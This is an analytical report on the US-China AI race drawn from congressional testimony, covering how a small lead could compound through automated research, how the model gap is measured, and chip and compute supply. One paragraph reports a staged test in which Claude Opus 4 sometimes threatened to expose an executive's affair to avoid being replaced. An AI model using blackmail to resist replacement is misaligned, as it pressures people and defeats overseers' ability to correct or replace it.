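Clark (2025) gave the Select Committee a non-financial reason to care about market share. Anthropic had asked DeepSeek's R1 models to act as online content moderators, with few instructions about what to remove. The updated R1 showed a bias that matched known Chinese government restrictions. Both models were also harsher on content that criticized human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. People running a foreign website could introduce that bias without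 noticing if they used R1 to screen comments. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Kratsios mainly wants to sell chips to friendly countries, and Mast mainly wants to keep them from China and its allies, so their aims are compatible for most countries. They conflict over China itself, where every chip Nvidia sells adds to the American share of the market but, in Mast's view, also gives away part of a military advantage.

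Mark Beall separated the commercial and military contest with China, which he thought America could win, from the race toward superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived". He called the second a race of "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. Surviving would mean that nobody in either country builds a system that people cannot control. Beating China commercially and militarily would not ensure that, so Beall was open to narrow talks with Beijing.

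Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the same problem at the hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. She asked whether the whole world could suffer if China or Russia lost control of its own advanced systems, even if America had been careful. Her time was running out, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

Clark's view was between Beall's and that of the members who talked only about winning. He wanted America to win but called winning "necessary but not sufficient". He also described AI as a proliferation problem as much as a rivalry between great powers. A country that gets the technology first can still do badly on proliferation, which also depends on how many people have the technology and how careful the least careful of them is.

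### How a small lead could become decisive

Torres's claim about the first country to reach superintelligence depends on an argument that Mast summarized. He said that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" because AI helps to improve other AI.

The argument starts with one country's companies having somewhat better models than the other's. At some point those models become good enough to do AI research, and the leader's progress speeds up. The follower's models are not yet good enough, so its progress continues at the old pace, and the gap widens during the months when the follower is trying to close it. The leader's next models are even better at research, which speeds it up again. Eventually the leader has abilities, perhaps in hacking or weapons design, that the follower can't defend against, and can use them to stay ahead permanently.

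Much of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose the follower is six months behind, which is about where Clark put DeepSeek's R1 models at their release on some of Anthropic's tests of abilities relevant to national security. Suppose also that automated research makes the leader three times faster. The follower needs six months to reach the point at which the leader sped up. In that time the leader makes 6 × 3 = 18 months of progress at the old pace, so its lead grows from six months of work to 18.

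If the follower then also becomes three times faster, the gap stops growing and stays at 18 months' worth of progress at the original pace. The follower still reaches each level of ability six months after the leader, as it did before either sped up, but the leader's advantage in ability on any given day is larger than it was.

So the lead is decisive only if the leader uses its extra ability within those six months to keep the follower from catching up. It might disable the follower's data centers, or build defenses good enough that the follower's later systems no longer matter. Torres did not explain how being first would lead to setting the world's rules.

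The argument is stronger if each advance in ability brings another increase in speed. Suppose the leader's speed triples again after those 18 months' worth. Over the next six months, the leader makes 54 months' worth of progress, while the follower, now at triple its original speed, makes 18. The gap has grown from 18 months' worth of progress to 54, although the follower is still six months behind on the calendar.

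### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that nothing leaks to the follower, that neither chip shortages nor slow experiments delay the research, and that the speed-up lasts. The table shows how the gap changes under other assumptions. Time starts when the leader speeds up, and the gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Case | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
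|---|---|---|
| Each side triples its speed on reaching the same point | 18 | 18 |
| The leader's speed triples again after 18 months' worth of progress | 18 | 54 |
| The follower, short of chips, only doubles its speed | 18 | 24 |
| Copying cuts the follower's delay from six months to two | 6 | 6 |
| Half of research time goes on experiments that AI cannot speed up | 9 | 9 |
| The speed-up lasts only three months for each side | 12 | 6 |

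Leaks could undo the advantage completely. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the Select Committee that stolen weights would give China a frontier model's full capabilities without the cost of training it. If China stole the leader's research model on the first day and had enough chips to run it, the gap would close almost at once. Copying by more ordinary means would also help. A follower that cut its delay to two months would be six months of work behind, no further than when it started. Some leaks are legal. Beall pointed out that Chinese developers can download an open-weight American model and run it on chips they already have.

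A company could respond by keeping its best model for its own researchers. That would prevent competitors from distilling it by asking it questions, though they could still try to steal it. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell how far ahead the company was.

Experiments are a different kind of obstacle, because developers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes many chips and a lot of time. Mahmood noted that research and experiments use the vast majority of the computing power at many frontier developers. An AI system that thinks of ideas and writes code faster does not make the chips faster. Suppose a research project takes 12 months, half of it spent waiting for experiments. If AI triples the speed of the other half, the project takes eight months, so the leader is only one and a half times faster overall. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would still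 take six months, which is twice the original pace.

A shortage of chips would slow the leader, but it would probably hurt the follower more. If the leader tripled its speed and the follower could only double its own, the gap would keep growing after both had automated their research. By the end of the first year, the follower would be 24 months' worth of progress behind. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified alongside Mahmood, wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. A compute bottleneck therefore makes a sudden leap less likely, but it also makes it harder for China to catch up if a leap happens.

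The speed-up might also fade as researchers used up the easier discoveries. If it lasted only three months for each side, the gap would widen to 12 months' worth of progress, then shrink back to six after the follower's own speed-up, leaving the leader with no lasting gain.

The argument depends on how good each side's models are at AI research, so the six-month figure may be the wrong one to use. Clark reported that the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 managed a median speedup of 8.5 percent on the Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 sped up another model's training by 200 percent. A Claude model released seven months before that update had managed 26.25 percent, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind on this task. If that pattern held, China would take longer to automate its AI research than its overall lag suggests. But Anthropic was testing a rival's model, and the result is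 now about 18 months old.

The leader also has to trust the system that does the research. Clark told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about a staged test in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. When Nathaniel Moran asked how America could make the most of automated research, Clark said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. In the example, the leader gives up three months' worth of progress for each month spent checking the system. Skipping the checks would make the race toward superintelligence more dangerous, because an unexamined system would be building the next one.

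### Does China want AGI?

Along with claiming that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, Krishnamoorthi gave the Select Committee examples of how China used AI. He accused the head of Huawei of developing AI that could pick out Uyghurs for arrest, showed a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party. These are good reasons to worry about what Beijing would do with more powerful AI. But they all involve existing AI, and none shows that China is trying to build a system as capable as human experts.

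Ten months later Chan told the same committee nearly the opposite. He wrote that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. He cited the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, both of which he described as efforts to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. He added that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for defense and attack, so a focus on the economy does not make China's plans harmless.

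The dates support Chan's reading of the earlier plan. Beijing adopted it five years before ChatGPT, when few governments took AGI seriously as a near-term goal. Beijing does aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it cannot have set that goal in response to the race that American witnesses now describe.

Mahmood presented China's ambitions as far more threatening. He works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He cited the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which the Chinese Communist Party hopes to dominate AI worldwide by 2030. That goal is much broader than AGI, since a country could dominate AI by making the most widely used models, the best robots or the cheapest chips. The government program to race to AGI that Mahmood mentioned was the one the US-China commission had proposed for the United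 States.

He also warned that Beijing might pool the country's chips and researchers and nationalize the industry. As early signs, he said that China had subsidized up to half the power costs of some large AI data centers and had reportedly begun giving businesses vouchers for computing power. The power subsidies would suit a national AGI project. The vouchers fit Chan's account better, because giving computing power to many businesses spreads AI rather than concentrating it.

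Chinese companies' stated goals can differ from the government's. Chan acknowledged that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, "also talk about trying to achieve AGI". He mentioned Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for its work on handling very long texts with much less memory and computing power. That work is little evidence of the company's ultimate aim, since more efficient models are useful to anyone short of chips, including a company that wants to build AGI.

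Pottinger provided some evidence that Chinese developers do measure themselves against the American frontier, which suggests that they are interested in leading. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026, the Alibaba scientist Lin Junyang said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said the gap might even be widening.

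So at least some Chinese companies want to build AGI, while the government's published plans are about using AI widely. The United States seems to have a similar split. Washington's AI Action Plan, as Kratsios described it to Congress, is about regulation, energy and exports, while the companies say they are building AGI. The two governments' published plans may differ less than the race framing suggests. The companies differ more, in what they can afford. Chan wrote that Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, compared with $650 billion in 2026 alone for the four largest American cloud and internet companies. An all-out push to dominate AGI would presumably cost more than Alibaba was spending.

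Chan attributed China's priorities partly to policy and partly to constraints, above all the shortage of chips and capital, which leaves some doubt about how long those priorities will last. China's plans would look the same whether its leaders prefer factories and hospitals to AGI or have settled for those uses because they cannot compete at the frontier. In the first case, more chips would mostly go to factories and hospitals, but in the second, they could change the leaders' minds.

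Beijing does have something like a Manhattan Project for chips. Chan made that comparison about its effort to build a largely self-sufficient semiconductor industry, and China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led controls. Most of those chips could serve AI applications across the economy just as well as an AGI project, so the chip program does not show how China will use them.

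China might also approach AGI without making it a national goal. Chan noted that Chinese labs were working on coding and on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Automated AI research would require those same abilities. A company could develop them to sell office software and later use them to build better models. Mahnken and Mahmood both called China a fast follower, meaning that it adopts and improves what others invent. A fast follower does not need to believe in AGI until someone else has shown that it works.

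Many Chinese companies give their best models away, which is evidence against a hidden AGI program. If the Chinese government believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world, it would have little reason to let American rivals download China's most advanced work. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies that are behind have commercial reasons to publish, and the government might stop them once they were ahead. Much still seemed to be unknown in June 2025, when Clark told Moran that American intelligence agencies urgently needed more resources to find out how advanced Chinese systems were and whether those systems could carry out AI research.

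Krishnamoorthi's claim is too strong for the public evidence. Chan's is better supported as a description of what the Chinese government says it wants, but it does little to rule out a secret program or a change of policy. Signs of a policy change would include Chinese labs no longer publishing their best models, or Beijing moving most of the country's advanced chips to one or two labs.

### Criticism of the race talk

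Some people who take AGI seriously think Congress talks about China too much. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praised Moran for asking about automated research at the June 2025 hearing but complained of "way too much obsession with 'beat China'". The objection is partly that members spent time agreeing that America must win when they could have asked what would happen if it did.

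Members also cited the race as a reason for almost every policy they already favored. In the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Krishnamoorthi used it to defend federal research grants and foreign-born scientists. Torres used it to argue for clean-energy tax credits, and Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, for apprenticeships. Tokuda used it to argue against cuts at the agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity. Darin LaHood asked whether letting states regulate AI would keep America from winning. Some of these may be excellent ideas, but an argument that supports all of them does not help Congress choose among them. It also tends to make any policy's drawbacks look small compared with the harm of losing to China.

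By 2026 some of the language had become explicitly moral. Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, reported a think-tank event that June at which Jim Banks called it "a moral race" and Mast cast America as the superhero. This view has some basis, since R1's bias as a content moderator is a small example of why it matters who makes a widely used model. But the moral framing makes it harder to discuss dangers that both countries share. It also makes it difficult to propose the common safety protocols, and even channels of communication with China, that Chan recommended where the two countries' interests overlapped.

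A race can also become real because one side believes in it. Chan wrote that American export controls on technology under Trump and Biden had shocked China's leaders into making chip self-sufficiency a priority. Similarly, if senior politicians in Washington keep saying that the first country to reach superintelligence will set the rules for the world, officials in Beijing may conclude that they should try to get there first. Chan did not make that claim about AGI, and nothing in his testimony suggests it has happened yet.

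Defenders of the race framing have a reasonable answer to much of this. Beall told the Select Committee that he was grateful for the constant headlines about a race with China, because they showed that America had at least partly woken up. And if a small lead could become decisive, it would be reckless to slow down because of China's present intentions, which could change faster than America could rebuild its lead. But this answer depends on a small lead becoming decisive. If copying keeps China close behind, or the need for experiments limits the speed-up, coming first would matter much less, and Chan's contest over who puts AI to the best use would matter more.

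## How far ahead are American models, and is the gap growing?

Witnesses who gave Congress a figure in 2025 and 2026 said the best Chinese models were about six or seven months behind the best American ones, and measurements from late 2026 mostly support that estimate. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, partly because some researchers measure it in months and others in points or percentages.

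### What Congress heard

Michael Kratsios told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that America held "a comfortable lead in AI" in 2020 and that the gap "had begun to close significantly" by 2024, according to The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*. The article reported no measurement of the gap for either year.

Jack Clark had given the Select Committee much more detail in June 2025 to support his figure of a six-month American lead over DeepSeek's R1 models. One set of ten challenges in Anthropic's tests required models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The May 2025 update of R1 solved three of them every time, and succeeded about 40 percent of the time on one that the original R1 had never solved. But a Claude model from October 2024 did better on six of the ten.

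The update did much worse on tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, scoring about 22 out of 100, while a Claude model from February 2025 scored about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May, scored over 80. R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in a different test, which covered biological weapons. The six-month figure was therefore a rough summary of very uneven results.

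Anthropic kept these tests private so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Clark wrote that the updated R1 had looked close to the frontier on some public tests but not on Anthropic's. Because the tests are private, outsiders cannot check the results.

In April 2026 Mahmood told the same committee that Chinese AI was "generally considered to be about seven months behind", citing the research organization Epoch AI. Chan put the American lead at "several months or more" in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), which included a chart from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that American models were the best in the world, but that the lead was hard to measure and did not amount to much time. Outside Congress, Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, said that the United States was "only six to nine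 months ahead" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

### Where the seven months came from

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day when the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. If the best Chinese model in December is as good as the best American model was in May, the lag is seven months. Epoch averages the lag over every day since 2023.

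The lag averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. It then fell sharply, which supports what Kratsios said about 2024. Epoch's data starts in January 2023, so it can't be used to test his claim about 2020.

The three-year average that Mahmood cited understated how far behind China was when Epoch published it in early January 2026. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released the previous April, so the lag was more than eight months. The wide range of lags also weakens Mahmood's argument that the pattern was too consistent to result from independent work.

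A few months later, China was closer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch later gave it 151.6 points. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. By the rule Epoch used in January, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release.

### Open-weight models are not the same as Chinese models

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and of four months between January and May 2026. This lag is easy to confuse with the gap between American and Chinese models. Someone who compared Mahmood's seven months in April with Epoch's four months in May might wrongly conclude that China had almost halved the gap in a few weeks.

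The two figures compare different groups of models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the groups overlap a lot. But Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and some of Alibaba's best models are closed. In 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind, American open-weight models could keep the first lag short without affecting the second.

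The 2026 calculation also uses a more lenient rule. Every score on the index is an estimate, so Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, which can happen even when the open-weight model is probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

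The open-weight lag grew by a month between the two periods, so this measure does not show China catching up. If anything, it suggests China fell further behind, but a month is a small change when the estimate can vary by two months depending on the rule.

### Turning points into months

The lag in months depends on the gap in points and how fast the index rises. If an index rises by 15 points a year, a model that is five points behind is four months behind.

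The size of the gap in months depends on how fast the index is rising. Epoch AI found that the index's frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Models without reasoning improved by only six points a year. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year but would have been 16 months at six.

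Seven months is more than the four Epoch reported for the same period, but close to the six it found under the stricter rule. The remaining one-month difference is unsurprising because improvements arrive with each new model rather than a little each day.

The same lag in months can also correspond to different gaps in capability, depending on how fast models improve. Hammond estimated that the task lengths METR measures double every four to seven months. Suppose China stays exactly four months behind. If task length doubles every seven months, American models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as Chinese models can (2^(4/7) ≈ 1.5). If it doubles every four months, they can handle tasks twice as long.

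| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every seven months | Ratio if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4 |

The lag can even shrink while the ratio grows. If China cut its lag from six months to four while the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the ratio would rise from 1.8 to 2. A witness could then truthfully tell Congress either that the gap had narrowed by a third, measured in months, or that it had widened, measured as a ratio. To keep the ratio at 1.5 after the same speed-up, China would have to cut its lag from four months to a little over two.

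An official who wants to know when China will have a model that can do something dangerous needs the lag in months, while a general who wants to know what each side's models can do today needs the ratio or, better, a direct test of the relevant ability.

### What government testers found

US government testers have reported a slightly longer lag than most. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

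CAISI's other reports also found that American models lead. In a November 2025 evaluation published on its website, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It concluded much the same about Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, calling it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI (2026)). Trump's AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. That is a reason to compare its findings with those of testers who have a different mandate.

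The UK's AI Security Institute measured the gap in July 2026, though only for hacking. It ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Jack Clark reported the results in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was a bit longer on cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a long attack on a simulated network.

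Another Chinese model did much worse that month on a harder kind of test. The British institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's summary of press coverage, *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while leading American models managed it in 20.

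These results are compatible with a lag of four to seven months, although they look worse for China. A model only a few months behind can score zero on a task that requires every step of an attack to work, because completing most of them earns no credit. The Decoder thought Kimi K3's results fit the institute's earlier estimate.

Easy tests cannot show which models are ahead, because nearly all of them pass. In a test reported in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of them got all the site's functions to work.

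### Why percentages look so small

Some of the most optimistic estimates for China express the performance gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

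A percentage can be misleading when a scale has no natural zero. On one leaderboard, people vote on which of two models built the better web page. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports ratings of 1,593 for GLM-5.2 and 1,654 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a gap of less than 4 percent. Under the usual formula for such ratings, which comes from chess, voters would prefer Claude's page about 59 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the percentage gap to about 2 percent without changing any votes.

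Epoch's index has the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.35, 7.75 points higher. That gap is less than 5 percent of GPT-5.5 Pro's score, but at 14 points a year it equals more than six months of progress.

So a gap can be 3 percent and six months at the same time. The two reports do disagree about who led. Stanford reported that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. A country can lead on one set of tests and not on another, so Stanford's finding is good evidence that Chinese models were competitive on some tests but weaker evidence that they had caught up in general.

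If the scale stays the same, a change in the percentage is more informative than the percentage itself. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9 to 6 percent in the month that GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents, so the drop probably reflects a real improvement.

### What the comparisons miss

Nearly all these comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Epoch points out that leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company matches it in October, outsiders measure a lag of six months, but the real lag is nine. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they usually release them quickly. The real American lead is therefore probably larger than the measured one, though nobody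 outside the companies knows by how much.

Epoch thinks tuning for benchmarks also hides part of the lead. Open-weight models tend to trail closed models by more on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Clark's experience with R1 fits this explanation and is a good argument for funding government testers to write new questions.

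Researchers also have to decide which American model to compare with a Chinese one. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models rarely have identical scores. A researcher can compare the Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth line drawn through all the American scores. The British institute placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The choice between these two changes the lag by three months, which is half of the lead researchers are trying to measure.

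The size of the gap also depends on the day of the comparison. Kimi K2.6 was about six points behind the best American model when it came out, and almost eight points behind three days later, when GPT-5.5 Pro was released. News coverage tends to follow releases, so a strong Chinese release leads to headlines about China catching up when the gap is smallest.

These scores don't account for price. In the coffee shop test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $48.99, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08. For the price of one attempt with Claude, a customer could have made four with Kimi. If a weaker model succeeds 40 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts give an 87 percent chance that at least one works. Repeated attempts help only when the result is easy to check, and a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time. But for a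 lot of ordinary programming, a lower price can make up for a model being several months behind.

OpenAI's budget model, GPT 5.6 Luna, also built the same site cheaply, for $4.35. Much of the price difference was therefore between expensive and cheap models rather than between American and Chinese ones.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese models are popular with developers because they are cheap and open. Chan told the Select Committee that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Developers also build more new versions from Chinese models than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama, which was once the standard choice. Chan said teams from Japan to Africa were using Chinese models.

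American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, have also adopted Chinese models that run on local servers, according to El Financiero. The San Francisco startup Polsia, which sells AI agents that run businesses, cut its AI costs from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder, Ben Cera, said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

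Cera's comment suggests that the spread of Chinese models is poor evidence that they are as good as American ones, since he chose a model that was good enough and much cheaper. Download figures are also a flawed way to compare countries, because nobody can download a closed model. The most capable American models are closed, so they do not appear in those figures, however many people use them.

Other figures favor the American companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Chan also acknowledged that closed models had made American companies far more successful commercially.

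The popularity of Chinese models matters most for the contest Kratsios described, over whose technology the rest of the world builds on. China can be six months behind at the frontier and still win many customers abroad, since few need the best model in the world. Downloads matter much less for who reaches AGI first. They are evidence that Chinese developers have made good, cheap models, but not that they are about to overtake the best American models.

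### Is the gap growing?

The measurements disagree about the direction. The table includes those with at least two readings.

| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, open-weight behind closed | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber skills only | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Narrower |
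| Bloomberg Intelligence | 10 to 15 percent (year to mid-2026) | 6 percent (June 2026) | Narrower |
| Artificial Analysis, best Chinese model behind best American | 3 points (February 2026) | 18 points (November 2026) | Much wider, but the method changed |

The last row looks the most dramatic but needs the most caution, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests between the two measurements. In February 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The best Chinese score fell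 between February and November even though Chinese models had certainly not got worse, so part of the gap's growth from 3 to 18 points must come from the new method.

Some of the gap is probably real. Tom's Hardware also attributed it to a jump in American models' ability that autumn, and reported that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. It cited an Epoch estimate that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It suggested that the lag could reach nine months, but gave no measurement to support that. In December, 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

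A lag of six and a half months is very close to Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025. The lag was over eight months in January 2026 and about five in April. China has probably stayed roughly six months behind, with swings of two or three months in either direction. It gained on America in the first half of 2026 and lost ground in the autumn. The gap between what American and Chinese models can do on a given day has probably grown, because the same lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster.

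Congress usually hears a more exciting story than this. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, notes that tests kept showing China behind over the past year, while people kept describing it as catching up or even winning. Qian thinks many Americans are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's R1 and suspect that China has some other advantage that benchmarks don't measure, such as its electricity supply or its engineers.

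Even when the lag is steady, China can seem to be constantly catching up, because every few months a Chinese company matches a model that had seemed far out of reach. It is easy to forget that American companies have moved on by then. But each match still matters for national security. If a new American model can help someone attack a power grid and Chinese models are six months behind, officials have about six months to repair the weaknesses before a Chinese model can do the same.

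## Do chips, energy, money and talent favour the US or China?

A single release can change the model rankings in a day, but chip factories, power stations and research careers take years to build. Witnesses who want to know how the gap between the US and China will change therefore often look at the inputs to AI models.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), an early example of the argument, predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but held that America's larger advantage was the number and quality of its AI chips. The prediction was wrong, since every frontier model on Epoch AI's index was still American at the end of 2025. The country with more chips stayed ahead, which gives some support to RAND's emphasis on chips.

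Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that keeping the US lead would depend on energy, talent and, above all, compute. He said China was investing heavily in all three and "meaningfully lags only on compute", which would make the US lead heavily dependent on that one input.

### Compute

Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, told the Select Committee that compute was the "single most important input to winning". Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said a lack of talent, data or cash wasn't holding back either country. He quoted DeepSeek's founder, who said "the embargo on high-end chips" was the company's problem and funding never had been.

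Researchers add up different chips in "H100-equivalents", which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. This measure is imperfect because a chip also needs enough memory and good software, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* By the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has ended up with 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, about seven times China's share of about 10 percent, which includes chips China made itself.

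Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that world AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If American compute grew at the same rate, the current ratio between the two countries means that the US was at China's present level about 20 months ago (3.3^1.65 ≈ 7.2). Chinese models are only about six months behind, so Chinese developers are doing much better than one would expect from their chips alone. Chan said this was probably due to a mix of efficient design, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation.

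Other estimates of China's share are similar. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11 percent, measured by the electricity the chips use, and assumes it will reach about 15 percent by 2031. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put it at 15 percent in May 2025 but covered only large clusters of chips, so the difference does not show that China's share has since fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

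But national totals do not show how much compute goes into any one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top American labs use only part of the world's supply. China's 10 percent share of that supply comes to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.2 million, judging by Epoch's comparison of it with a Huawei site. If Beijing pooled the country's chips, as Mahmood warned it might, one Chinese lab could have more compute than Colossus 2. But the chips are of different types and spread across many places, and the companies that own them already have customers to serve.

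### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Domestic chips have gained a large share of China's AI chip market, which can make China seem to be catching up quickly. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. Domestic chips took 41 percent in 2025, by Chan's figures, and more than half by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

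But a domestic company's share can rise because Nvidia sells less. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, reported figures from the research company IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. IDC's growth rates for different chip types imply that the whole market grew only about 5 percent, to two million chips. Many of the additional chips were specialized for tasks such as running finished models.

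Some Chinese plans also look optimistic. Chan told the Select Committee that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. By IDC's figures, it had 5 percent of the market in the first half, or about 100,000 chips. It would have to ship four times as many in the second half to reach its target.

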